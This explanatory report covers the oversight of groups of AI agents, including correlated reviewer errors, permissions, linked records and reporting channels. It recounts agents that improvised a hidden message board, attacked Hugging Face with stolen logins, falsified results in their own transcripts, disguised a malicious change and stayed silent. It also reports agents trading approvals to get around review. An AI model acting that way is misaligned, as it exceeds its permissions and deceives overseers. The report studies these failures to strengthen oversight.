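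When one machine stops, the rest of the group has to adjust. In a warehouse, a central program can mark the stopped robot's cell as blocked, reroute the other robots around it and give the stopped robot's job to another. Without a central program, nearby robots have to notice the obstacle and hold a new auction for the job. Either way, the group loses time. If robot A breaks down before starting, B has to do both jobs, which takes 5 + 9 = 14 minutes.

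Vehicles that travel close together have much less time to react. Suppose two lorries drive at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and can brake equally hard. If the second gets a radio message and starts braking a tenth of a second after the first, it needs a gap of at least 2.5 metres. If the message gets lost and the second lorry takes half a second to detect the braking with its own sensors, it needs 12.5 metres. Lorries that rely on messages to drive 3 metres apart would then crash.

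When two robots carry a heavy table, an immediate stop by one can make the other drop its end. They need to agree beforehand on a way to stop together, such as lowering the table first.

Hammond and colleagues cite researchers who emphasise that people must be able to intervene in an operation involving autonomous weapons and end it. A command to stop cannot reach a drone if an enemy has jammed its radio link, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it should land, return or continue. They also have to decide what the other drones should do when one leaves the group, since jamming may prevent those drones from finding out why it left.

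## Why is a group of agents harder to oversee than one?

People have to notice that a group of agents is doing something wrong before they can stop it. A person can check a single agent by reading its whole transcript and comparing it with the task. The same check on one member of a group may reveal nothing wrong, because the harm can come from how several agents' actions combine.

### Acceptable actions that add up to harm

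Suppose 50 care homes use purchasing agents, and each agent can order up to 100 boxes of gloves a week without asking anyone. Each home normally orders 40. After news of a factory fire, every agent doubles its order to 80 as a precaution. The region's only wholesaler has 3,000 boxes, enough for the usual total of 2,000 but not for 4,000. The first 37 homes get everything they ordered, the next gets half its order, and the last 12 get nothing.

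A manager who checks one order sees a sensible precaution that stays within the limit. Someone would have to add up all 50 orders to see the shortage coming, and the homes have no reason to tell one another what they buy.

Something similar can happen within one firm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two agents. One has to keep products in stock, and the other to limit the money tied up in stock. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. Each purchase complies with the rule, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts and ends up with too much of some products and too little of others.

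Researchers have also measured a real case, in which the two agents that left a bad copy on Lyu and colleagues' cluster had each done their own job and reported success. The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence for this difficulty, because anyone who read a transcript in which an agent used stolen login details would have seen the problem.

Testing agents one at a time can't reveal a failure that happens only when two of them interact. Ten agents form 45 pairs to test, and the outcome can also depend on which agent acts first. An operator can run the whole group in a simulation, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100.

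### How groups fail under a single operator

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their report for organisations that control every agent they run. Even in this case, which should be the easiest to oversee, they identify six ways a group can fail. The table uses their examples, which are all hypothetical.

| Failure mode | How it happens | Example |
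|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on another agent's error | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents buy materials and book lorries for ten times the demand |
| Communication failures | Agents understand a message differently | One agent calls a fragile substation "stable", another tells the public to use power normally, and the surge causes a second blackout |
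| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a weakness | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new kind of fraud |
| Conformity bias | Agents agree with one another instead of checking | A panel adopts one agent's plan for a social-media campaign and ignores better ways to reach customers |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | One agent orders extra games consoles for an expected rush while another raises the price so much that nobody buys them |
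| Mixed motives | Agents have targets that conflict | The retailer's two agents work against each other |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias are easy to confuse because in both cases an overseer sees a group of agents agreeing. Agents in a monoculture would make the same mistake even if they never communicated, whereas conformity bias spreads a mistake through communication, as each new agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the rest to agree.

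Reid and colleagues expect these failures to become more likely as a group moves from one orchestrator with specialised helpers to agents that organise their own work. They don't estimate how often each failure occurs. They focused on unreliable agents because they thought these caused most of the risk to organisations in 2025. The July agents were a different problem because they were often very good at doing things their operator didn't want.

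### More than people can read

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, to work out what those agents had done. There were roughly 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens (words or parts of words). A transcript of only one million tokens is about 750,000 words long. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need six working days to read it, and more than 30 years to read 1,300 of that length.

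The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They used about $400,000 worth of computation, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check all of it either.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it studied, and Wijk and colleagues worry that this made those agents look more honest or more impressive than they were. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

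The investigators' understanding also depended on which records they had. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. They thought then that "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project. On the third visit, with nearly all the transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually that of the coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments. They also learned that agents had falsified some of the results recorded in their own transcripts.

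At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false results. The ones found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. They also can't rule out that agents altered messages on the board before OpenAI copied it, or that GPT-5.6 Sol misled the investigators. Cotra told Axios that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but has no way to confirm this.

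A company that ran 1,300 unconnected agents would have just as much text to read, but it could learn a lot from a sample. Sampling works less well for a group, because a message may make sense only alongside the transcripts of the agents that sent and received it. In either case, a sample can miss rare events. If three of 1,300 agents considered alerting people, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have only a 21% chance of including at least one of theirs.

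People can also see part of a problem without recognising how serious it is. War on the Rocks points out that unauthorised messages between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but that the company did not understand their wider significance until a security alert in July.

### Reviewers that share blind spots

Operators can use several AI models to check work that people have no time to read. Suppose three models each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If the models are identical, they miss the same faults, so together they still miss 10%.

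Real models fall somewhere in between. Researchers describe how far two models' errors coincide with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each of two reviewers misses a share p of faults, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations by having models choose the better of two answers when the right choice was known. The table applies the paper's results for 400 such choices to reviewers that each miss 10% of faults.

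| Two reviewers | Correlation of errors | Faults both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 1.0% |
| One leading model and one small open model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two small open models | 0.20 | 2.8% |
| Two Gemini models | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical reviewers | 1 | 10.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using reviewers from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent checks. Including smaller models added more independent information, but a vote among 11 mixed models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

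Researchers also convert the correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent reviewers, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of reviewers. By this measure, the three leading models count as about 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number describes how much information the overlap removes and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even larger loss with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation of 0.39 made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same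 answer, it was right 91% of the time.

Hard questions explain only a small part of this overlap. Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them, and these differences in disagreement accounted for about 7% of the gap between the models' actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so on some disputed questions the models may have shared a reasonable minority view. Most of the nine models are also old now.

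Newer models will not necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. But the overlap varies a lot between pairs. In four example pairs from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), both models gave the same wrong answer to between 2% and 47% of the difficult science questions that at least one of them got wrong.

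Even a copy of the same model can be a useful reviewer, because finding a fault is a different task from avoiding it. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed their own code after a program had proved that it contained security flaws. They recognised 70 of 89 pieces as vulnerable. But the prompt asked them to look for security problems, and every piece had one, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise on sound code.

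These experiments show that an operator shouldn't assume that models make mistakes independently. But none of them measured how often several models overlook the same misconduct in agents' transcripts, so the 6% in the table may be too high or too low for transcript review.

### Who made the decision?

When a single agent does something wrong, its operator can compare the action with the agent's instructions. In a group, the last instruction may have come from another agent, which was acting on a third agent's request. OpenAI told each of the July agents to use only the flaw specified in its task. By the time some of them attacked Hugging Face, they were working on assignments from other agents.

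Agents also asked the message board for permission, as when one wanted to email the owner of a dataset. The board's approval can confuse an AI reviewer as well. One agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the investigators had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. It based this partly on the board's approval of the change, although no person had granted permission.

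An attack can also pass through several organisations. The July agents broke into a workspace that another company was renting from Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a base to attack Hugging Face. To cut them off, Hugging Face had to lock them out of its own systems and contact Modal. War on the Rocks argues that in such cases people may remain formally responsible while the practical ability to understand and intervene is split among several organisations.

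That argument comes from an opinion article, and the July incident supports only part of it. OpenAI ran every agent, so there is little doubt about which operator was responsible, but it was hard to establish how each decision came about. Responsibility is less clear in the glove example, where 50 owners each authorised a reasonable purchase and none of them caused the shortage alone.

Holding a company responsible also requires evidence that the company may control. OpenAI chose the period for Wijk and colleagues' investigation, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text, though they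 stand by their findings. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

### When a group is easier to watch

A single agent can keep a plan in its own context, but agents that work together have to put at least part of it where others can read it. Each message gives an overseer another chance to notice the plan. If a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging any one message about an attack, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100. But this assumes that the chances are independent, and they may not be, because a monitor that can't interpret the group's shorthand could miss all 100.

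Records from July were good enough to reconstruct much of what happened. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that sent them. They linked another six to a particular agent and could not explain the last one. This is strong evidence that people can investigate a group afterwards if they have its transcripts. But the tracing was done weeks after the attack, so it doesn't show that anyone could have kept up with the agents at the time.

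Reid and colleagues warn that agents that communicate only with one another may adapt their language to be quicker or more persuasive, until people can no longer follow it. The July agents still used recognisable English words, but the investigators found many messages hard to interpret without the surrounding transcripts.

Agents can check one another too. When one July agent predicted a wave of restarts from very little evidence, others quickly showed it was wrong. The veto on emailing the dataset's owner also held. But the agents never corrected their mistaken belief about the scorer, and nearly all the agents on the board joined the attack. These checks caught some errors that were easy to test, but rarely stopped misconduct that most of the group supported.

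When agents depend on one shared service, their operator can also intervene in one place. When heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in OpenAI's shared software service on 4 July, the company investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the service. That removed the agents' message board at once, which would have been much harder if they had communicated through hundreds of separate channels. But the replacement still let new agents build another board.

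Hugging Face's lockout also worked, in that the remaining agents' stolen login details were rejected. One agent reported on the board that its route no longer worked. But most of the agents had already stopped running by then, so the lockout doesn't show whether Hugging Face could have stopped the attack at its height. Agents also kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems afterwards.

When agents have different owners, each owner can normally stop only its own agents. The best place to notice a problem may then be a service that all the agents use. In the glove example, no care home can see the shortage coming, but the wholesaler receives every order and can compare the total with its stock before shipping any gloves.

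## What can people do to oversee groups of agents?

In November 2026, Hugging Face ran an experiment called PyBot, in which AI agents sent about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes in nine days. One agent tried to gain administrator access, but the server blocked the attempt. Changes had to be reviewed, but agents met this requirement by trading approvals, so changes could pass without independent scrutiny.

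The server only had to check which permissions the agent had. Reviews are harder to enforce, because software can confirm that a second agent approved a change but not that it examined the change carefully. Written instructions are weaker still, since an agent can ignore them. OpenAI had told its July agents to use only the flaw specified in their task, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face anyway.

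Enforced limits can have gaps too. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, concludes that OpenAI meant to let the agents on the German-speaking developers' wiki read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to post, so operators have to test the limits they set.

People can still check some of the work. If examining one change takes ten minutes, examining all 8,500 would take about 20 people working eight hours a day for the nine days, but one person could examine a random 5% in that time. If 1% of the changes had a worthless approval, that sample would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The person could then stop agents from choosing their own reviewers, although 95% of the changes would remain unread.

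The table lists the main measures open to people who run or depend on groups of agents.

| Measure | What it guards against | Main cost | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Agents using access their task doesn't require | Blocked work and less flexible agents | Operators and owners of the systems agents use |
| Identities and signatures | Impersonation, and actions no person answers for | Issuing, checking and cancelling credentials | Operators, or a shared service when owners differ |
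| Linked records | Failures nobody can trace | Storage and risks to privacy | Every operator involved |
| Limits on speed and numbers | More activity than people can review | Slower results | Operators and online platforms |
| A route for reporting problems | Agents noticing harm but telling no person | False alarms | Operators |
| Tests of whole groups | Failures that appear only when agents interact | Many expensive runs | Developers and operators |
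| Outside investigation | Companies being the only judges of their own failures | Staff time and exposure of confidential data | Companies, or lawmakers who require it |

### Permissions

An agent that lacks permission to do something can ask an agent with permission to do it. Security engineers call the second agent a "confused deputy" if it complies without checking that anyone authorised the request. Language-model agents are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. In their August 2026 study for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Gradient Institute researchers suggest narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates work and checking authority again at every sensitive step.

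Suppose a manager lets an orchestrator spend $5,000 on a conference, and the orchestrator lets a hotel agent spend $800 on rooms. If the hotel agent tries to buy a $600 laptop, the payment system should refuse, because the permission covers only rooms. If the manager cancels the trip, checking the permission at the moment of payment will also stop a booking that was valid an hour earlier.

Companies have long used similar rules for people, such as not letting the employee who requests a payment also approve it. PyBot's agents show how a group can get around that rule without any agent approving its own work. If agent A approves agent B's changes in return for B approving A's, each can get any change approved.

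Narrow permissions also make agents less useful. When the Gradient researchers consulted companies in mid-2026, those that let agents deal with customers usually gave them restricted jobs, such as extracting information from documents. Many of the more ambitious projects never got past experiments, because risk assessors would not approve an agent whose possible actions they couldn't list. The researchers suggest that people could approve an agent's plans one at a time, or widen its permissions as it builds a track record, as they might for an apprentice. Unlike an apprentice, however, an agent can't be held responsible for its mistakes.

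### Identities and linked records

If ten copies of an agent share one account, a log may show that the account deleted a file but not which copy did it or for whom. Each running copy therefore needs its own identity, which should be linked to a named person responsible for that copy. The Gradient researchers say companies can already do this with mature technology for managing employees' accounts.

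The July agents' signatures did not prove that an agent was entitled to its name. An operator can fix this by issuing the keys itself, but a valid signature still doesn't show that the sender had permission to do what the message describes.

To trace a failure through several agents, investigators also need a way to connect the agents' records. Suppose a reception agent passes a complaint to a refund agent, which passes it to a payment agent, and the customer gets $500 instead of $50. If each agent logs a shared case number, the message it received and how it interpreted that message, an investigator can find where the amount changed. Without a shared number, the investigator has to match three sets of messages by time and content.

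Recording how the receiving agent interpreted a message is useful because the message itself may not reveal a wrong assumption. In the Gradient researchers' invented example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the agents had to use a form with fields for the departure airport and class of travel, the booking agent would see that those fields were empty and ask.

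Software can also check forms more easily than free text. The researchers cite a finding that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems happened because agents coordinated badly, including by not asking for clarification. Forms therefore seem to address a common problem, but the finding doesn't show how many of these failures they would prevent.

Even with a complete record, people may not be able to identify a culprit if no single action caused the harm, as in the glove shortage. The Gradient researchers call this diffuse causation and suggest deciding beforehand which people will be accountable, instead of searching for one decisive mistake afterwards.

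The July investigation is the best evidence that detailed records are useful. But some agents had falsified results in their own transcripts, so operators should also record actions where the agents can't change the record.

Records also create privacy risks, especially if other agents can search them. In one set of tests the Gradient researchers cite, models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

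### Limits that people can keep up with

Suppose a company has three reviewers who can each check 40 actions a day properly, but its agents request 300 approvals a day. The reviewers could approve all 300 by reading less carefully, and the record would look the same as if they had checked each one properly. The Gradient researchers warn that repeated requests can lead people to approve by reflex. They recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

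The company could also let software approve small actions that are easy to reverse. If 200 of the 300 requests qualify, 100 remain for people, which is within their limit of 120. But many small actions can add up, as the retailer's purchases of $9,999 did, so the software has to check totals too.

The company can check whether reviewers are keeping up by planting known faults among the requests. If reviewers find 18 of 20 when they have plenty of time but only nine on an ordinary day, their workload is making them miss half of what they could find. The researchers also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep the skills to judge the agents' work.

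Limits are harder to set when the agents belong to many owners. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* describes this problem in Transformers, the company's open-source software library. Anyone can have a coding agent propose a fix for a known problem within seconds, but the teams that review these proposals are as small as before. A limit of one proposal per person would still leave them with 500 proposals if 500 people each sent one.

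Most of these proposals are incomplete or wrong, but Hugging Face found that they usually cluster around real problems, so rejecting them all would discard useful information. A reviewer could deal with 20 similar proposals together if software grouped them by problem, although bad grouping might hide the one that worked.

Operators can also cap the number of agents running at once and give each a time limit. Otherwise, helpers might keep working unsupervised after their orchestrator stops. The Gradient researchers recommend that a command to stop an orchestrator also stop every helper it started. These limits reduce the damage a runaway group can do, but a small group can still do harm quickly.

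Automatic monitoring can help people respond faster. According to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, Hugging Face used what it learned from the July attack to build Nightwatch, which monitors how a customer's staff use Hugging Face's platform and sends alerts about suspicious activity. In one published example, an account logged in from Paris and, eight minutes later, made a private dataset public from an address in Singapore. The first outside download came four minutes after that. A person who opened the alert after five minutes would have been too late to prevent the download, so a monitoring system may need permission to block access temporarily.

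Constant monitoring is also expensive. Hugging Face charges for Nightwatch and offers it only to business customers because the service has to process so much text. The company's published examples show what the monitor can catch but not how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

### A way for agents to tell people

Very few of the July agents considered alerting anyone to the cheating or the attack, and none did. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's researchers learned what had happened only after Hugging Face published an account of it. The agents stayed silent partly because they had nobody to contact, and a reporting tool would at least remove that reason.

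The tool should send reports to a person outside the group who can stop the agents. A warning posted on the agents' own board might reach only agents that already support the plan. The instructions should also make clear that reporting is part of every agent's job.

The number of false alarms determines whether people will keep reading the reports. If 1,200 agents each have a 1% chance of sending a false alarm each day, people will receive about 12 a day and can investigate them all. If the chance is 20%, they will receive about 240, and a few genuine warnings could easily go unnoticed. Rewarding agents for every report would lead to more false alarms, so training would have to reward accuracy.

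The evidence for a reporting tool is indirect. The July incident shows what can happen without one, but some of those agents didn't look for a person to contact and might have ignored a tool too. Zarov and colleagues' model also stopped reporting a simulated cyberattack as its training went on. Developers could test such a tool by planting an exposed password in a simulation and comparing groups that have the tool with groups that don't.

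### Tests of whole groups

The Gradient researchers recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment, then making the test more realistic as people gain confidence in the controls. They also suggest causing faults on purpose, for example by corrupting a file or shutting down a helper, to see whether the other agents contain the problem or make it worse.

Such tests can show where checking is most useful. The researchers cite a study in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. An operator with little money for testing might therefore start by planting mistakes in the plan.

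The number of possible input combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. If each of four agents can receive any of five inputs, there are 625 combinations, and running each one 20 times takes 12,500 runs. With eight agents, running each combination just once takes over 390,000 runs. Operators have to choose which combinations to run, and they may leave out the one that causes trouble.

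Games are a cheaper way to see how a group of agents behaves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test by researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs. They gave 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build the civilisation. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its ambitious plans. Later, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

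Testing one agent alone could not have revealed that behaviour. In another game, a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed it and shared ways to keep playing, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. The researchers thought the Minecraft bureaucracy resembled what they had seen in coding agents, but they based this impression on a small number of games. An operator would still have to test its agents on the work they will do.

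### Investigators from outside

The operator of a failed group has the best records of what happened and the most to lose from publishing them. Redwood Research states that Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their assessment. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail and gave the outsiders access voluntarily. Another company could refuse. If lawmakers required access after serious incidents, investigators would not need an invitation, but someone would have to define a serious incident and protect private data in the records.

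Without company access, the researchers at collusion.wiki could read what agents had posted on public sites but not the agents' private reasoning, so they could only guess at some of the motives. They couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They also couldn't recover some deleted pages, because the sites had not saved very short edits. But they could publish their data, with personal information removed, for anyone to check.

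collusion.wiki also gives some evidence that oversight worked once people noticed a problem. Agents' activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out about it, probably because the company intervened. OpenAI had less success with the message board in its software service, which agents soon rebuilt. The company planned further repairs after the attack, but Wijk and colleagues' investigation can't tell us whether those would stop another such group.

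Lessons from smaller failures are even harder to obtain. The Gradient researchers note that public incident databases mostly record harms that are already public, and that companies have reason to keep quiet about the rest. An operator may therefore have to discover on its own a problem that several others have already solved.

### When no organisation sees everything

All these measures are easiest to apply when one organisation runs every agent. The Gradient researchers structure their study around what changes when several organisations run the agents.

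| Setting | Who can act | What is hard to do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Keep up with the agents and understand them |
| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the group or a platform for what passes between them | See other members' records or reverse a completed deal |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents, with help from any shared standards | Make unknown owners follow the same rules |

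A company can move from the first setting to another without noticing. Suppose it builds a refund agent to serve people, and a customer uses a personal agent to make a claim. Two agents are now interacting, and the company controls only one of them. If it tested its agent only with human customers, the results may not apply to claims made by other agents.

Organisations with agreed rules need a contract and shared technical systems. The contract can set out what each owner must record, how to resolve a dispute and who pays for a loss. The technical systems can check identities, require a common message format and monitor patterns across all the agents. The Gradient researchers compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two countries' regulators and air traffic controllers follow a common framework.

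Members can get a wider view without pooling all their data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks shared patterns instead of customer data to improve fraud detection. The trial wasn't about supervising agents, but care homes could use a similar arrangement to share their total demand for gloves without showing one another every order.

Deals between organisations can also be hard to undo. If an agent promises to buy $50,000 worth of chairs, its owner can't cancel the order alone once the seller has accepted it. Any remedy depends on the seller's cooperation, the contract or a court, all of which work much more slowly than agents. The two firms could agree that large orders become binding only after a day, which would give people time to check them. The delay would matter little for office chairs but could make the agents useless for buying urgent medical supplies.

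The Gradient researchers recommend treating unknown agents on the open internet as untrustworthy by default. A website can exclude an agent that causes trouble, as the AI Village experiment eventually did with the agent that had invented a contact list. But the owner of an excluded agent can still use it elsewhere.

The study is more useful for identifying who could act than for showing that the measures work. It describes possible controls without prescribing any. It also found that companies in mid-2026 rarely connected agents from different business functions on purpose, so there was little experience to draw on.

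### Standards and liability

The Gradient researchers recommend that a company read existing guidance on single agents before it deals with the further risks of groups. They list a 2026 framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA; advice issued the same year by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance; and the security organisation OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agent applications.

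Standards for groups of agents are less developed. A standard called AIUC-1 requires a record of each step that agents take, which helps within one company. But the researchers say agent identity standards and methods for testing groups still need work. A company can give its own agents reliable identities today, but another company's systems may not recognise them, and that company may not know whom to contact when something goes wrong.

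Liability is also easiest to settle by contract. Suppose a hospital loses $10,000 because its purchasing agent wrote an ambiguous date and the supplier's agent misread it. The contract could make the supplier responsible for confirming dates, or divide the loss equally. Without such a term, the outcome would probably depend on what the firms had agreed and whether each had taken reasonable care. The agents can't pay damages, so any payment has to come from a person or organisation.

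Both sides may also lack the evidence they need, because each holds only its own agent's records. If the hospital has a log of the message it sent but the supplier refuses to disclose how its agent interpreted it, the hospital can prove that the message was ambiguous but not that the supplier's agent misread it. A contract that requires both sides to preserve and exchange records after a loss would help. Hammond and colleagues consider the law on responsibility underdeveloped, which is still a reason for caution when agents meet without a contract.

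People outside the deal are in a weaker position. A patient whose operation is postponed because of the late delivery has no contract with the supplier and probably doesn't know that two agents arranged the order. The owners can agree on how to divide the cost of compensation, but their agreement doesn't establish whether the patient has a claim.

### Keep agents apart or let them communicate openly?

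The simplest way to prevent agents from planning something together is to stop them from communicating. This also keeps mistaken beliefs from spreading, and it is essential when people want independent answers. A test can't measure what one agent can do if it gets help from a thousand others, and two reviewers provide less assurance if one has read the other's verdict.

But operators lose a lot of capability by keeping agents apart. Park and colleagues' teams of agents solved problems that independent agents rarely or never solved. Operators also have to find and close every channel between agents, including ones they never thought of as channels, and OpenAI didn't manage this in July.

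An official channel lets agents work together where people can watch. The operator can log each message, attach the sender's identity, limit the number of messages and shut the channel down. Agents with such a channel would also have less reason to improvise one, as OpenAI's models sometimes did in training. A message in a public wiki or a software cache would then be a clearer warning sign, because agents doing honest work would have an easier way to coordinate.

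People who monitor agents' messages may still not understand them. Agents may also learn to hide what they are doing if training penalises them for messages that a monitor objects to. The Gradient researchers therefore advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training. Developers may find this hard to accept, because it means not training on a known source of information about bad behaviour.

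An operator could stop agents from communicating when they take tests or review one another's work, and give them a recorded channel when they build something together. This combination is safer only if agents with an official channel mostly stop looking for other ways to communicate. To check this, an operator can give only some groups a channel and count how often each group leaves messages where it shouldn't.
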